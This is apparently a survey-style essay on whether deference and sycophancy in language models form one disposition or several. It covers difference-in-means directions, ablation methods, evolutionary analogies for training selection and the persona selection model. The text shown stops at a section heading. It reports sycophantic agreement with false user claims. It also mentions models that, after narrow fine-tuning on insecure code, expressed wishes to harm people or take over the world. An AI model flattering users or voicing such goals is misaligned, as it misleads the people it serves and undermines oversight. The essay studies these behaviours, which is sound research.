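# One Disposition or Several: Modularity and Ablation of Deference and Trust in Trained Neural Networks

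## What deference is and what it would mean for it to have parts

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers turn such networks into assistants with further training, and the assistants tend to go along with what they are told by their users, by sources that a prompt describes as reliable, and by whoever deployed them. Researchers disagree about whether this deference is one tendency or several. The answer matters to anyone who wants to reduce it, because training a model to stop giving in to mistaken users might not stop it from accepting a false web page, or might also stop it from accepting a correct one.

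A trivia question shows this tendency clearly. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, whether the moon Ophelia belongs to Uranus or Saturn. The model correctly answered Uranus. When they added the line "According to the verified source, the answer is Saturn" above the same question, it answered Saturn, although the line names no source and gives no reason. A user's unsupported claim can have the same effect. In an illustration from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, by Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5 asks for the answer, and the model replies 5 and compliments the user.

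### Deference, trust and sycophancy

Deference means adopting another party's answer or instruction because that party gave it. A model that would have given the same wrong answer anyway has made a mistake but has not deferred. Experimenters therefore usually ask each question twice, once plainly and once with the other party's claim added, and count only the questions that the model answers correctly when asked plainly. In this literature, saying that a model "knows" the answer means only that it passes this first test.

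Deference, as defined here, is not necessarily a fault. A model with an outdated fact should give it up when a good source corrects it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a change of answer by the support available at the time rather than by whether the new answer is true, because a model can be misled by a credible source or reach a true answer by accepting an unsupported assertion.

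The dispute about whether deference has parts concerns a disposition, a stable tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Researchers measure it as a rate over many prompts rather than by a single changed answer. Kumar and Chopra's examples show how much the response depends on the conditions. Asked in which century Louis IV and Louis V ruled France, Qwen3.5 correctly answered the tenth. It kept that answer when a note simply asserted the eleventh, when the note said "one source" suggested it, and when the note called it strongly suggested. It changed its answer only when the note cited a verified source. The verified-source note changed 44.9 per cent of all the answers that Qwen3.5 had first got right.

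Replies can also shift by degrees without flipping. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, took 349 propositions and generated prompts in which users lean towards or against each one without offering new evidence. Other language models then estimated how much support each prompt, and each reply, expressed for the proposition. The score comes from a line fitted within each proposition:

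logit(support in reply) = α + β · logit(support in prompt)

Here logit is the log-odds of a probability, and the score is the average β times 100. At a score of 20, replies move about a fifth as far as the user's stance. Claude Fable 5 scored about zero in conversation and +19 when users gave it a task that depended on the claim. All 18 models in the test scored higher on tasks than in conversation, so we can't say how deferential a model is without specifying the prompts.

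Trust is narrower than deference. It means treating a party's statement as evidence that the statement is true, and it is one possible cause of deference. A model might also repeat a user's error because its training rewarded agreement, or follow an instruction that involves no judgment about what is true. The model's answer can be the same in each case.

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user or flattery, so a model that accepts a false encyclopedia entry is not sycophantic. In practice, people use the term more loosely. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3 per cent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem but differed widely over which behaviours qualify. Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on one benchmark the paper discusses, which tests whether models yield to factual rebuttals,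 but the least sycophantic on another, which covers validation and framing in personal advice.

One difficulty is that a model can defer in its judgement whether or not its manner is warm. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, imagine a user who likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge to be bad. A reply that sympathises with the user's taste and then lists the poem's flaws is warm but not deferential. The model does defer if it flatly states that the poem is good, even though that reply has no warmth.

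A model can defer to the user, to a cited source (such as a textbook, a web page or the output of a software tool), to the system instruction (text that the deployer places ahead of the conversation), or to the developer who trained it. A source mostly supplies claims to believe, while a system instruction mostly supplies orders to follow. Kumar and Chopra point out that a model could accept a document's claims without following its orders. For example, it could ignore a web page's command to abandon its task but still believe the page's false account of what the task involves. This gives some reason to expect that deference has parts, but only enough to justify looking for them inside a model.

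### What a model has inside it

A transformer, the design behind these models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which has 4,096 numbers in GPT-J, a model discussed below. Each layer of the transformer in turn computes an update from this list and adds it to the numbers. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from one token's list to another's. Without them, the words "verified source" at the top of a prompt could not affect the answer at the bottom.

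A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, which is why researchers talk about directions. To find one for deference, a researcher runs the model on prompts where it defers and on prompts where it does not, averages the residual stream over each set, and subtracts:

w = mean(activations when it defers) − mean(activations when it does not)

The vector w, scaled to length one, gives a direction. If deference leaves a consistent trace in the residual stream, w should point roughly along it. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine, which is 1 when they coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. A component is a part that somebody proposes as a unit of explanation, such as a direction, an attention head or a set of weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets). To ablate a component, researchers remove its contribution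 and measure how behaviour changes.

In post-training, developers train a text predictor further to turn it into an assistant, using example answers and ratings of the model's own answers. Raters tend to give higher scores to answers that affirm the user, which is the usual explanation for sycophancy.

### Behaviour, mechanism and history

The question of whether deference is one thing combines three separate questions: whether its forms rise and fall together across models and prompts, whether they use the same internal mechanisms, and whether training favoured them as one trait. Evidence for an answer to one of these questions is often weak evidence for an answer to the others.

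Deference to users and trust in sources could look like a single trait in behaviour even if separate mechanisms produce them. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopt an answer from the user with how often they adopt one from a source that the prompt calls trustworthy. The rates were 21 and 27 per cent for Claude Opus 5, and 78 and 98 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. One trait that is stronger in Sonnet 5 would explain this pattern, but so would a difference in confidence. As Shapira and colleagues note, a model that assigns a high probability to its own first answer will be hard to move, whoever suggests another. Two separate mechanisms would then rise and fall together because the same confidence limits both.

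A single mechanism can also look like two dispositions. Suppose a model has one component that registers an endorsed answer and weights it by the credibility of its source. If the weight for users is close to zero, the model will follow textbooks and ignore users, and an observer will count two dispositions. Something like this may be true of GPT-5.4. In Kumar and Chopra's comparison, a verified source raised its rate of wrong answers by 34.5 percentage points, while a user claiming expertise lowered it by 3.1. Those figures are consistent with either two mechanisms or one that discounts users.

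Identical behaviour can also come from different mechanisms. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations of social pressure. A classifier given only the model's text identified the mode 57.8 per cent of the time, whereas the model's internal representations of the modes separated perfectly from layer 14 onward. This shows that the model represents the modes differently, but it would take an intervention to find out whether its answers depend on that difference.

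Training history does not settle whether two behaviours share a mechanism. If agreement with users and agreement with cited sources share one, rewarding the first will increase both, even if raters never see a cited source. Training might also reward both in the same examples and build two mechanisms. Nor does the history settle what the model responds to now, since a habit that began with human approval can persist when there is nobody to please. Shapira and colleagues found that models shifted towards a user's false claim by a similar amount when the prompt told them that only a private grader would see the answer. This is evidence against a mechanism that tracks the audience, but it does not show that approval played no part in building the habit.

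### What the two views predict

The argument for treating deference as a single disposition is that a useful model revises its answers in light of new information in the prompt, and a user's opinion is one more piece of that information. Shapira and colleagues call this in-context updating, and they treat capitulation to a false user claim as ordinary updating that gives a weak claim too much weight. If they are right, models that resist users should also resist good sources. An intervention built only from examples of deference to users should also weaken the response to textbooks, and a search for the parts of the network responsible for deference should find largely the same ones whichever party it starts from. A developer who suppresses sycophancy by damping this process would also make the model less likely to revise its answers when given good evidence.

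The component view starts from the point, argued by Vennemeyer and colleagues, that agreement and flattery need not share a cause just because both are called sycophancy. If the view is right, one intervention should lower deference to users while leaving deference to sources roughly unchanged, and another should do the reverse. Fixes should also fail to transfer, so a model that no longer yields to users would still need separate treatment for yielding to search results.

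Neither view requires a perfect result. Any two forms of deference require the model to read a question and choose an answer, so there is bound to be some spillover even between separate mechanisms. Some difference is also bound to appear within a single mechanism, because prompts that cite a source differ in wording and position from prompts that quote a user. Kumar and Chopra suggest one possible intermediate arrangement, as an interpretation rather than a finding, in which a large shared signal represents that somebody has endorsed an answer and a smaller signal represents who it was. Removing the shared signal would make deference look like one disposition, while removing the smaller one would make it look like several. The two camps really disagree about how much of the behaviour each signal accounts for.

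They also do not always divide the same set of behaviors. Vennemeyer and colleagues separate agreement from praise. Shapira and colleagues group agreement with users together with learning from sources, and they found no consistent evidence that user agreement shares a mechanism with inflated feedback or excessive validation. Both could be correct, in which case sycophancy would have at least two parts, while deference to claims would be a single disposition.

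### Five definitions of trust and one vector

The first difficulty with trust is that the word has several meanings. *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2026) compares five accounts of human trust, each with its own list of components, to see which best matches the internal representation of trust in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters.

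They used GPT-4o to write one-line stories about two software engineers, Katherine and Alice. For each concept, 100 stories displayed it and 100 displayed its opposite. In the trust stories, for example, Katherine either trusts Alice or does not, and in the competence stories, Alice is either competent or not. They ran the stories through GPT-J, subtracted one set's average activations from the other's, and averaged the difference over all 28 layers to get a vector for each concept. They then calculated the cosine between the trust vector and the vector for each ingredient of trust, such as competence.

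| Account | What trust is | Mean cosine | Ingredients above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castelfranchi | A mental state resting on beliefs about the other's competence, willingness and predictability | 0.73 | 8 of 10 |
| Marsh | A probability that the other will act helpfully, or at least harmlessly | 0.70 | 7 of 9 |
| McAllister | Belief in a colleague's reliability, together with an emotional bond | 0.67 | 4 of 5 |
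| McKnight | Initial trust, drawn from general disposition, institutional assurances and beliefs about the person | 0.66 | 5 of 6 |
| Mayer | Willingness to be vulnerable to the other | 0.45 | 5 of 9 |

Debnath and colleagues conclude that GPT-J's trust is closest to Castelfranchi's account, but the ranking is fragile. Mayer's account comes last because of two ingredients, benevolence at −0.14 and risk at −0.85. Its other seven average 0.72, almost the same as Castelfranchi's. Counting high-scoring ingredients favours accounts that list more of them, and McKnight's does best by proportion. The threshold of 0.6 for a high score is also not very demanding, since Debnath and colleagues set it at a level that a fifth of all pairs in a separate set of emotional concepts exceeded. The stories about risk described Katherine as willing to take a risk to help Alice, which is quite different from Mayer's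 idea of making herself vulnerable to Alice, and that wording may explain much of the strongly negative score.

"The trust component" is an underspecified target for ablation. An experimenter who ablates a vector for confidence in someone's competence is testing a different hypothesis from one who ablates a vector for willingness to be vulnerable, even if both call their target "trust".

Debnath and colleagues' work on GPT-J gives no evidence about deference. Their trust vector comes from stories in which one colleague trusts another, so it may represent a topic that GPT-J can recognise in text. A model could represent one character's trust in another in detail and still reject every unsupported claim its user makes. Debnath and colleagues propose adding such vectors to a model's activations to change its behaviour, but they did not test this, and they studied only one model. *Sycophancy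 as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) also lacks causal tests so far. It reports a preliminary result that, in several small models, the sycophancy vector was closest to one for extraversion. Even when two vectors both affect behaviour, they can have a high cosine and different effects. Kumar and Chopra's directions for source and user endorsements had cosines between 0.90 and 0.99, but in three models removing one had a markedly different effect from removing the other.

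## Whether training selects a disposition whole or in parts

We can learn little from a direction in a finished network about how the network came to have it. Suppose raters preferred answers that agreed with the user, and most of those answers also praised the user. After training, the model does both. Perhaps the raters liked praise, or perhaps praise became common only because it appeared in the same answers as agreement. Biologists have argued for decades about the same ambiguity in evolution and have terms for it.

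### Selection of a trait and selection for it

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, distinguishes selection *for* a trait from selection *of* a trait. There is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait when organisms that have it are fitter on average than organisms that lack it, whatever the reason. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008), Sober stresses that only the first is a claim about causes.

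Sober's book *The Nature of Selection* (1984) illustrates this with a toy, a closed cylinder containing balls and a stack of discs whose holes get smaller from top to bottom. When a child shakes the cylinder, the smallest balls fall to the lowest level. If all the smallest balls are green and no others are, there is selection of green balls but selection only for small ones, because a ball's colour doesn't affect whether it fits through a hole.

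The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that biologists can make this distinction in nature. If two traits always occur together, he argued, only a selecting agent or a law about which trait is fitter could make it true that selection favoured one and not the other, and evolution has neither. Sober replies that causal facts are enough. The toy's mechanism sorts balls by size and not colour, as Fodor accepts, so a small red ball would reach the bottom if someone put it in, whether or not anyone ever does. Sober sees no reason why nature should lack such mechanisms.

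The same check works for raters. A researcher can write answers that agree without praising and answers that praise without agreeing, and see which ones raters prefer. Suppose that ratings follow a simple rule:

rating = a · agreement + b · praise

Suppose raters give an answer 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it does not, whether or not it contains praise. Suppose also that half of all answers agree, and that praise appears in 80 per cent of the agreeing answers and 20 per cent of the others. Answers with praise will then average 0.8 and answers without it 0.2. Someone who saw only these averages would wrongly conclude that raters reward praise for its own sake.

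From here on, "training selects for a behaviour" means that the behaviour's own effect on the training objective makes it more common. Whether a behaviour meets this definition depends on which objective we mean. Developers often train a second network, a reward model, to predict human ratings, and then use its scores to train the assistant. If agreement and praise nearly always coincide in the rated answers, the reward model may start to give points for praise itself. The assistant's training would then select for praise even though no rater cared about it. *The natures of selection* raises a related objection to Sober's account of evolution, that there is no principled way to decide which features of a population count as contributors to fitness. Researchers who study training have an advantage here, because they can edit an answer and check whether the reward model's score changes.

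### Where one trait ends and another begins

Sober's distinction presupposes a list of traits, and biologists do not agree on how to make one. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin raised the problem in a 1979 essay. Their central example was St Mark's in Venice, where domes resting on arches leave curved triangular spaces that they called spandrels. Gould (1997), in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, defines spandrels as necessary by-products of another design decision, rather than adaptations useful in themselves. The human chin may be a spandrel. Gould and Lewontin argued that it results from changes elsewhere in the skull and jaw, in which case it is a mistake to ask what the chin is for. DiFrisco and Ramsey (2023), in *Adaptationism and Trait Individuation*, point out that the 1979 essay calls the question "what is a trait?"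 vital but omits it for lack of space.

Deference to users could be a byproduct of several traits that training selected for separately. A model might give in to a user because it has little confidence in its own answer, looks for relevant information anywhere in the prompt, and writes politely.

Lewontin (1978), in *Adaptation*, also gives conditions that organisms must meet for selection to shape a single trait. One is quasi-independence, which means that a trait can change in many ways, at least some of which do not alter other traits in a way that works against the change. Traits need not vary alone. Lewontin describes an enzyme that makes a poison harmless by turning it into an insoluble pigment. Selection for detoxification spreads the enzyme and also changes the animal's colour. The new colour does no harm, so it does not work against selection for the enzyme, and it needs no adaptive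 explanation of its own. Praise could spread in a similar way during training if it does not lower ratings.

Forty years after the spandrels essay, Olson (2019) concluded in *Spandrels and trait delimitation* that the metaphor is worth rescuing for the unresolved issue it raises of trait delimitation, or how to divide organisms into subsets that biologists can study and that make biological sense. One option is to count as a trait anything that selection can change separately from the rest of the organism. DiFrisco and Ramsey show that this produces far too many traits. In an experiment they describe, Weber bred flies for an altered shape in an apparently arbitrary patch of wing less than 0.2 millimetres across. The patch responded to selection, and the rest of the wing stayed largely the same. By this standard, a wing contains an indefinite number of overlapping traits.

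Fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of examples, creates the same difficulty. A developer might well train a model to defer to users about geography and to nobody about chemistry. That would show that training can produce a geography-only form of deference, but not that the original model had a component for it. DiFrisco and Ramsey also require that a method of counting traits not assume the answer to the question under study. Counting one disposition for each thing that raters rewarded breaks this requirement, because it assumes that each reward builds exactly one disposition.

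### What carries over to gradient descent

According to Lewontin, natural selection rests on three principles: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Training a single network does not fit this description, because there is no population and nothing reproduces. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains the network, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the objective and then adjusts all the parameters at once, so a useful variant does not have to appear first.

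We can still work out when one behaviour will bring another with it. Let A be how often the model agrees with users and P how often it praises them. Suppose that raters reward agreement alone, with weight a. In an idealised training step of size η, praise changes by approximately

ΔP ≈ η · a · (∇A · ∇P)

Here ∇A is the list of parameter changes that would raise agreement fastest, and ∇P is the same for praise. The product in brackets is positive when the changes that make agreement more common also make praise more common. Praise is then the counterpart of the enzyme's colour, and can become more common even though it earns no reward.

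The formula also shows why we learn less from quasi-independence in networks than in animals. Some change to the parameters will raise agreement without changing praise unless ∇A and ∇P are collinear, which is unlikely in a model with billions of parameters. But gradient descent moves in the direction that raises the rating fastest, whatever else that changes. So a developer could probably train agreement without praise, but that isn't evidence that the original training kept them separate.

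Variation among answers matters in reinforcement learning but not in supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. If every agreeing answer also contains praise, the scores cannot be used to tell the two apart. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce every word of example answers written in advance. Any compliment in those examples is therefore trained directly, even if the person who chose them was thinking only about agreement.

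Sober's distinction survives these differences because it concerns causes. We can ask whether praise affected the objective without supposing that models compete or breed.

### Four combinations of history and mechanism

Training history does not determine whether two behaviours share a mechanism, so four combinations of history and mechanism are possible. The table shows them for deference to users and deference to sources.

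| | One shared mechanism now | Separable mechanisms now |
|---|---|---|
| Training raised both forms together | Raters reward agreement with any claim in the prompt, and the network develops one process for all of them | Raters reward both forms in the same answers, and the network develops a process for each |
| Training raised each form separately | Raters first reward agreement with users, and a later stage that rewards the use of documents strengthens the same process | Each reward develops its own process |

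Ablation can help distinguish the columns, but its expected result is the same in both rows because it acts on the network as it is now.

An ablation result could still shift our opinion about a model's training history if we already believed, for example, that joint rewards usually produce shared mechanisms. But support for that belief would have to come from studies of training, not from an ablation experiment on one finished model.

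The most direct evidence on whether training selects deference whole or in parts comes from training runs that reward one form of deference and leave out the other. A researcher could reward agreement with users, keep cited sources out of the training data, and then test whether the model has also become more willing to accept a false encyclopedia entry. If it has, deference to sources can grow without being rewarded directly. This result would not show that the same thing happened in a commercial model, because the developer may have rewarded both forms.

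Checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, show when each behavior appears. If a model follows sources at an early checkpoint and starts to yield to users much later, a single reward probably did not produce both behaviors. If both increase at the same time, the result is harder to interpret, because two separate rewards in the same data would produce the same pattern.

Comparing the trained model with its base model, the text predictor before post-training, can show which dispositions were already present. The base model might repeat an answer attributed to a verified source because documents usually go on to agree with the sources they cite. Post-training would then have preserved or strengthened this form of deference without creating it. A fair comparison is difficult because a base model acts as an assistant only if the prompt sets up a dialogue for it to continue.

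### Warmth training and agreement with false beliefs

One large experiment trained models to be warmer and found that they also became more deferential. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations between people and a chatbot and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style while preserving their meaning and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the warmer replies.

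They tested each model before training and after two passes through the data. The questions covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. In some versions the user added a wrong answer, an emotion, or both. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rates were than the originals', on average.

| What the user wrote | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
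| The question alone | 7.43 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These averages come from several statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little. They are also near or below the low end of the 10-to-30-point range in Ibrahim and colleagues' abstract.

Deference explains only part of the increase in errors, since the warm models made 7.43 points more errors even when the user had stated no belief. A false belief added roughly four more points, and sadness without any false belief raised errors by about as much as the false belief did. Warmth training therefore seems to have made the models less accurate in general and also somewhat more deferential.

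Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether any fine-tuning on this data would have had the same effect by training three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Training for warmth changed only some behaviours. Warm and original models scored similarly on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b fell 8.6 points on the knowledge test, and they refused harmful requests at similar rates.

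If the rewriting changed only the warmth of the replies, this was selection for warmth and selection of deference. GPT-4o was instructed not to change their content, but it may sometimes have done so. Ibrahim and colleagues define warm style partly by validating language, and a reply that validates the user is already partway to agreeing. They checked 50 rewritten messages against the originals. If a modest share of the other replies had become more agreeable in substance, the fine-tuning would have trained agreement directly.

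The experiment does not show where the link between warmth and agreement came from, because all five models had already been through post-training. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that it came either from human conversations, which often set warmth against honesty, or from earlier preference training in which raters rewarded warmth over correctness. Warmth training on base models would help to separate these explanations. If deference rose there too, the link would probably come from the pretraining text. For the open models, Ibrahim and colleagues saved eight checkpoints over ten passes through the data, and warmth rose sharply during the first two passes and then levelled off. Measuring agreement with false beliefs at the same checkpoints would show whether it rises in step with warmth or lags behind.

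### When training copies only the wording

Deliberate attempts to train a disposition can fail in a way that matters for how we count dispositions. In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, Sadasivan (2026) tried to teach five small models (0.6 to 2.3 billion parameters) to check their own work, admit uncertainty and use feedback. Larger models wrote example answers that displayed these habits, and Sadasivan fine-tuned the small models on those answers.

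Qwen3-0.6B's initial gains from training, 15.3 points on a coding test and 33.9 on a measure of awareness of uncertainty, disappeared on a second check. The coding test had cut answers off at 512 tokens. When Sadasivan allowed 1,024, the trained model scored 28.0 per cent, compared with 36.0 for the original. The other gain came from a judging prompt that counted hedging phrases as a sign of good judgement. With identical prompts, the trained model scored 12.07 out of 25 and the original 12.39.

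In a further test, the models were told that their first answer was wrong and given a chance to correct it. The trained model did so in 7.5 per cent of cases and the original in 10.5 per cent. Training had taught it to write phrases such as "let me reconsider" without making it any better at correcting its errors. After training on questions about French cooking, Gemma 4 E2B included 37.9 per cent of the required facts, down from 45.2 per cent, although the training examples contained the right answers. Sadasivan argues that training strengthened the style because it was the same in every example, while the content varied.

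Sadasivan also tried to shift dispositions without training, by damping the attention heads that seemed most closely related to them. None of the five attempts produced a clean improvement, and the one that looked promising failed to replicate with a different random seed.

None of this tests deference, and models this small may be unable to check their own answers. But it does show that training can produce the wording of a disposition without the behaviour. A model trained on examples of polite disagreement might learn to write "I see it differently" and then give the user's answer anyway, and a judge that looked mainly at the phrasing would record a success.

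However, uniform style cannot fully explain the warmth results. As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained models on cold replies that were also uniform in style, and those models stayed about as accurate as before or improved, so something specific to warmth caused the errors.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives the most developed argument that training changes dispositions in bundles. It starts from the fact that a base model learns to predict text by and about many kinds of people and characters, and has to model their personalities to do this well. Post-training then refines one character, which the paper calls the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves.

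The theory makes a prediction about each training example. We ask what sort of character would give this reply to this prompt, and expect training to make the Assistant more like that character. In symbols, this resembles Bayes' rule:

P(character | prompt, reply) ∝ P(reply | prompt, character) · P(character)

If one character has several traits, evidence for the character makes all of them more likely. A developer who rewards only agreement might still get a model that flatters, because characters in the training text who agree with everything also tend to flatter. In Sober's terms, there would be selection for agreement and selection of the character's other traits.

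The main evidence comes from fine-tuning models on narrow tasks. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which models expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world after researchers trained them to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century. Bird names have no obvious technical link to the number of states, but a person who used the old names might well give the old number.

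Inoculation prompting provides a more exact test. Researchers train the model on the same insecure code but change the prompt so that the user asks for it, and the model no longer becomes broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues argue that this is because writing insecure code on request is not evidence of bad character. The replies are the same in both runs, so the replies alone cannot explain the difference.

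Marks and colleagues also draw on studies suggesting that post-training reuses a model's existing internal features. Features that represent a concept before post-training tend to represent a similar one afterwards. A feature for sycophancy is active on ordinary text in which people behave sycophantically, and when researchers added it to a model's activations, the Assistant became sycophantic.

The persona selection model predicts that deference comes bundled with other traits, but not which ones. Suppose training rewards a reply that gives in to a user's false claim. A people-pleaser, a credulous person and an obedient employee would all write that reply. The people-pleaser also flatters but has no reason to believe a web page, while the credulous person believes the web page but may never flatter. The employee follows the deployer's instructions as well as the user's. So the model is compatible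 with Vennemeyer and colleagues' view that agreement and praise are separable, and it does not imply that deference to users and deference to sources are a single disposition.

This flexibility is also a weakness, because once researchers know a result, they can usually think of a character who fits it. Warmth training lowered accuracy but left refusals intact, which fits a kind person who tells white lies but does not help with crimes. If refusals had also weakened, the result would have fit a kind person who finds it hard to say no. The theory is more informative when researchers write down the character and its other traits before running the test.

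The narrow fine-tuning results have other explanations too. Traits may change together because they depend on some of the same parameters, even if nothing in the network corresponds to a character. The inoculation result counts against the simplest version of this idea, but the model may have learned to produce insecure code only when someone requests it.

Sadasivan's results are also hard to explain with the persona selection model. Someone who checks their work and admits doubt is a recognisable sort of person, so the theory predicts that training on hundreds of examples of that person's writing would make the networks behave more like them. Instead, the networks picked up only the phrasing. They were very small, however, and Marks and colleagues list dependence on scale among the questions still to study. Marks and colleagues also say they are unsure how fully the theory explains assistants'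 behaviour.

Inoculation prompting could test the theory on deference directly. A researcher would fine-tune one copy of a model on replies that accept users' false claims, and another copy on the same replies, but with the user openly asking the model to play along in each prompt. Both copies would then answer questions that come with a false encyclopedia entry but no user opinion. The copy trained without the request should accept more of the false entries if training on deference leads the model to portray the Assistant as credulous, but the two copies should accept them at about the same rate if it leads the model to portray the Assistant as a people-pleaser.

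## How a component is ablated and what each method can distort

Ablation experiments change a trained model's activations (the numbers it computes) while it processes a prompt. Unlike fine-tuning, they leave the model's weights unchanged. To ablate a component, the experimenter must replace its value with another, and the choice of replacement can account for most of the measured effect.

### Replacing a component's value

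Suppose an attention head seems to carry a source's endorsement forward to the point where the model produces its answer. Let A(x) be the head's output on prompt x. The experimenter runs the model on x, overwrites A(x), lets the later layers run as usual and records how the answer changes. The common methods differ in what replaces A(x).

| Method | What replaces A(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
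| Mean ablation | The average of A over many prompts |
| Resample ablation | A(x′), where x′ is another prompt drawn at random |
| Counterfactual ablation | A(x*), where x* is the same prompt without the feature under study |

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of damage from replacing a component's output. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers would have used, and only this damage reflects what the component contributed. Spoofing inserts false information. For example, if a source in the resampled prompt vouched for Jupiter, later layers may process a question about Uranus and Saturn as though someone had endorsed Jupiter. Setting a head's output to zero can also spoof, because the head may never output anything near zero on ordinary text, and training has not prepared later layers for it.

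Their remedy, optimal ablation, replaces the component's value with the constant that disturbs the model least:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M(X, a), M(X) ) ]

M(X) is the intact model's output on a random prompt X, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a constant a, and L measures the difference between the two outputs. Fixing the component at a constant removes all its information about the particular prompt, so any further damage under zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing.

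Li and Janson measured this in GPT-2 small (2019) on incomplete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". They ablated attention heads and MLP blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token separately. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7 per cent as much as resampling and 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under the other three methods therefore came from the value that replaced it. The ratios may not hold in larger models, but a claim that some head is necessary for deference is weak if it rests on zero ablation alone.

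Counterfactual ablation ranked the components in nearly the same order as optimal ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 between counterfactual and zero ablation. It needs matched pairs of prompts, which are hard to write for many tasks but easy for deference, because the endorsement can be removed from any prompt that has one. Li and Janson object that the replacement value A(x*) still depends on the original prompt x and so may pass on useful information about it. This is a drawback when measuring everything a head does, but it helps when the aim is to remove the endorsement and keep the question.

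### Removing or adding a direction

Most work on deference ablates directions in the residual stream instead of whole heads. Suppose the residual stream has only three numbers, and the average activation is (2, 1, 2) on plain questions and (5, 5, 2) on the same questions with a source's endorsement. The difference in means is (3, 4, 0). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

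Projection removal subtracts from an activation whatever lies along v:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

For the endorsed average, h·v is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Subtracting 7v, which is (4.2, 5.6, 0), leaves (0.8, −0.6, 2). For the plain average, h·v is 2, and subtracting 2v also leaves (0.8, −0.6, 2). The two averages are now identical, so the later layers can't use the difference between them. Kumar and Chopra multiply the subtracted part by a strength α, so α = 1 removes all of it and α = 0.5 removes half.

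Steering adds a fixed amount of the direction:

h′ = h + av

Setting a = 5 turns the plain average into the endorsed one, (5, 5, 2), and setting a = −5 turns the endorsed average into the plain one. Steering moves every activation by the same amount, while removal subtracts more from activations that started with more of the component.

Projection removal is a form of zero ablation. In the example, it changes the plain prompts' average value along v from 2 to 0, a value that neither average had before, so spoofing is possible here too. An experimenter can avoid it by restoring the plain value, h′ = h − (h·v)v + 2v, which turns the endorsed average into (2, 1, 2). A simple test of whether the problem matters is to run the removal on plain prompts, where it should change few answers.

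Papers also differ in where they intervene. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) adds a direction at one selected layer but removes it at every layer. If the direction were removed at only one layer, later layers could write it back into the residual stream.

### Why the contrasting prompts matter

A difference in means captures everything that differs on average between the two sets of prompts, including differences the researcher did not intend. Kumar and Chopra's authority direction combines three averages: μN for plain questions, μC for questions where a verified source endorses the correct answer, and μW for questions where the same source endorses the wrong one.

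v ∝ (μC − μN) + (μW − μN)

Using correct and wrong endorsements together should cancel much of what is specific to seeing a false answer, but it does not cancel the effect of the note itself. Both sets of endorsed prompts contain an added sentence that favours an answer, and the plain prompts do not. As Kumar and Chopra acknowledge, the contrast therefore includes the presence of an endorsement as well as its authority. Removing this direction might weaken the response to any endorsement. Subtracting the average for hedged notes from the average for verified ones would come closer to isolating authority, and subtracting the average for user notes would cancel what users and sources have in common.

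Differences in topic can affect a direction in the same way. Joad and colleagues computed directions for several kinds of refusal, including refusals of hateful requests and requests too vague to answer. They used the same pool of harmless prompts as the baseline for ten of their eleven directions, so the differences among those ten come from the prompts that the model should decline. But hateful and vague requests also differ in subject matter. Kumar and Chopra avoid this problem when they compare sources with users by keeping the question and wrong answer the same and changing only the attribution.

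### Necessity, sufficiency and decoding

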